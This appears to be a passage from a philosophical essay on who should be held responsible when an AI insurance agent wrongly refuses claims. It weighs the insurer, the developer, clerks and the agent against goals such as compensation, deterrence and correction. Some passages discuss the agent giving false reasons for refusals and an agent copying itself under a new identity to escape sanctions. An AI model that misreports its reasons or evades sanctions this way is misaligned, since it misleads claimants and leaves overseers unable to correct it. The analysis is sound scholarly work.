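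In a second experiment, the researchers showed new participants the rules and rewarded them for guessing how most others would judge each contribution. More than half rated putting in nothing as "very inappropriate", although it was the best choice for the group. Some participants also saw records of earlier games with punishment, and the more punishment they saw, the more strongly they condemned putting in nothing. This result is only a correlation among 30 people, but it suggests that punishment may help create the moral opinion that people then use to defend punishment. If insurance staff have watched managers reprimand clerks for years, their belief that clerks are to blame is weak evidence that the clerks are responsible.

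Rewards can have a similar effect. Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020) found in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* that wasteful contributions increased when participants could reward each other. A company that praises clerks for clearing files quickly could keep a bad review system going without reprimanding anyone.

Richerson and his co-authors argue that groups with different customs compete, and that the customs of successful groups spread. This gives some reason to think that better arrangements win eventually, but a custom can help a group win without being better for everyone it affects. Their examples include the Nuer, cattle herders in southern Sudan, whose marriage payments helped them maintain larger tribes than the neighbouring Dinka. The Nuer could therefore field larger forces, and they expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the 19th and early 20th centuries.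 Competition between insurers could likewise spread the habit of blaming clerks, if insurers that blame clerks spend less on testing and can charge lower premiums.

Someone needs goals to judge which viable equilibrium is best, because they have to compare the arrangement that has survived with others that could also last. Survival alone doesn't make an arrangement the best one.

### Different parties for different goals

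A pluralist would say that one assignment doesn't have to suit every goal. The insurer could give the claimant the money and an apology, while a regulator presses the developer to correct the agent and prevent repeats. Each goal then goes to the party that scores highest on it, and no goal has a shortfall.

Leibo and colleagues propose letting societies separate the parts of personhood, just as someone can have the right to use a piece of land without the right to sell it. They also list several purposes of sanctions, including deterring others, taking a faulty system out of use and reforming it. These purposes can require different measures. For instance, suspending the claims agent immediately stops further refusals but does not repair the agent.

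Duffy also assigns responsibility differently for legal and moral purposes. In a footnote on timfduffy, he says that legal accountability should generally fall on the developer, the user or whoever runs the model, because holding a model or an instance legally accountable isn't practical. He still leans towards holding the instance morally responsible.

The pluralist's plan is attractive, and the law already follows it to some extent: courts award compensation while regulators order repairs. But the assignments can interfere with each other. Suppose a developer has 2 million dollars and owes claimants 1.5 million. If a regulator first fines it 1 million to deter other developers, claimants will get at most two thirds of what they are owed. Dividing responsibility also makes it easier for each company to send the claimant to the other. The arrangement in the last row of the table avoids some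 of this trouble by giving the claimant one party to deal with and letting the two companies settle the rest between themselves.

Pluralism, which lets the assignment of responsibility vary with the goal, works better for duties than for guilt. One company can have a duty to pay while another has a duty to make repairs. It makes much less sense to call a clerk guilty when the goal is deterrence and innocent when the goal is compensation.

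### Verdicts that ignore the goal

Someone who thinks moral responsibility depends on what people deserve would say that the question is who is guilty, whatever the goal. If an engineer hid the postcode problem, the engineer is to blame, whether the claimant wants money, an apology or a safer agent. On this view, a verdict that changes with the goal identifies only whom it would be convenient to pursue.

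The objection is right about blameworthiness. The insurer's largest shortfall of 0.1 in the table doesn't prove that it is guilty, because the scores could have come out the same if it had done nothing wrong. And as Queloz warned, people who see blame only as a tool may no longer be moved by it.

Two-level instrumentalists can accept most of this, because the practice's rules about knowledge and intention don't change whenever a claimant wants something different. People who believe in desert can reply that the rules would still change if the purpose of the whole practice did. That is true, but almost everybody shares the purposes Vargas proposes, such as making co-operation possible, and few could give them up.

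Any verdict reached without considering goals will stay the same when the goal changes, even if it is wrong. A rule of always blaming the youngest employee would pass this test. Desert theorists therefore need a separate argument that their verdicts are correct. They can also disagree with one another, as Zimmerman and his opponents do about people who didn't know they were doing wrong. The verdict in such a case depends on which theory of desert is applied, though not on the goal.

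Baum and colleagues separate the duty to explain what happened from blame. Who has that duty may change less when the goal changes than who is to blame. A true explanation helps with every goal in the original table, and with retribution too, because a false one misleads claimants, engineers and investigators. Only a goal such as protecting the insurer's profit gives anyone a reason to prefer a false explanation.

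### When the system's reasons are unreliable

The score of 0.6 for correcting the system assumed that complaints to the agent lead engineers to the fault. If a false reason sends the engineers to the upload page instead, the score might drop to 0.1, which would raise the system's shortfall on correction from 0.3 to 0.8. Its largest shortfall would still be 0.9, because it has no money to pay with, so it would be a worse choice but keep the same place in the table.

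The reliability of an agent's reasons matters more if the agent can pay. Roman slave owners could give a slave a separate fund for doing business, called a *peculium*, and the owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring AI agents to have something similar. Suppose such a fund raised the agent's score for compensation to 0.9, and the risk of losing it raised the score for deterrence to 0.6. The agent's largest shortfall would be 0.6, on recognition, if its reasons were reliable, and 0.8, on correction, if they were not. Holding this agent responsible is therefore less stable when people can't trust its reasons.

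The choice of goal also changes what "the system" means. For someone who wants compensation, it means the particular agent that has the money, while for someone who wants the fault corrected, it means every copy that shares the fault. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether anyone would hold all versions of a machine responsible for what one of them did. A company also has many parts, but a claimant can pursue all of them together under its registered name.

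Organisations resemble AI systems in some ways. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Christian List has argued that some AI systems are like group agents, such as companies, and could bear a form of responsibility. Companies also give false reasons and can avoid penalties. Leibo and colleagues worry that an agent could escape a sanction by copying itself under a new identity, and compare this to a "phoenix company", which an owner sets up to avoid an old company's debts. But a court can order a company to hand over its records and question its staff separately, so the court doesn't have to rely on the company's own explanation.

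False or incomplete reasons can also affect whom people blame. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that people may see a system as blameworthy if it gives reasons that go against what they expect of it, and that this could obscure the humans' responsibility. A claimant who read "we refused your claim because of your postcode" might blame the agent, while one who read about a missing document might blame the clerk. In both cases, the generated text would have directed blame towards one of the two weakest options in the table.

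Organisations keep their advantage only if they check their systems' reports. If the insurer relies on the agent's letters while the developer runs its own tests, the insurer's score for correction might fall to 0.2. Its largest shortfall would then be 0.7, and the developer alone would be the more stable choice. If both companies rely on the letters, both might score 0.2, and the insurer's largest shortfall would return to 0.1. The insurer would look nearly stable again, but only because no other option corrected the fault any better, and the agent would go on refusing people because of their postcodes.
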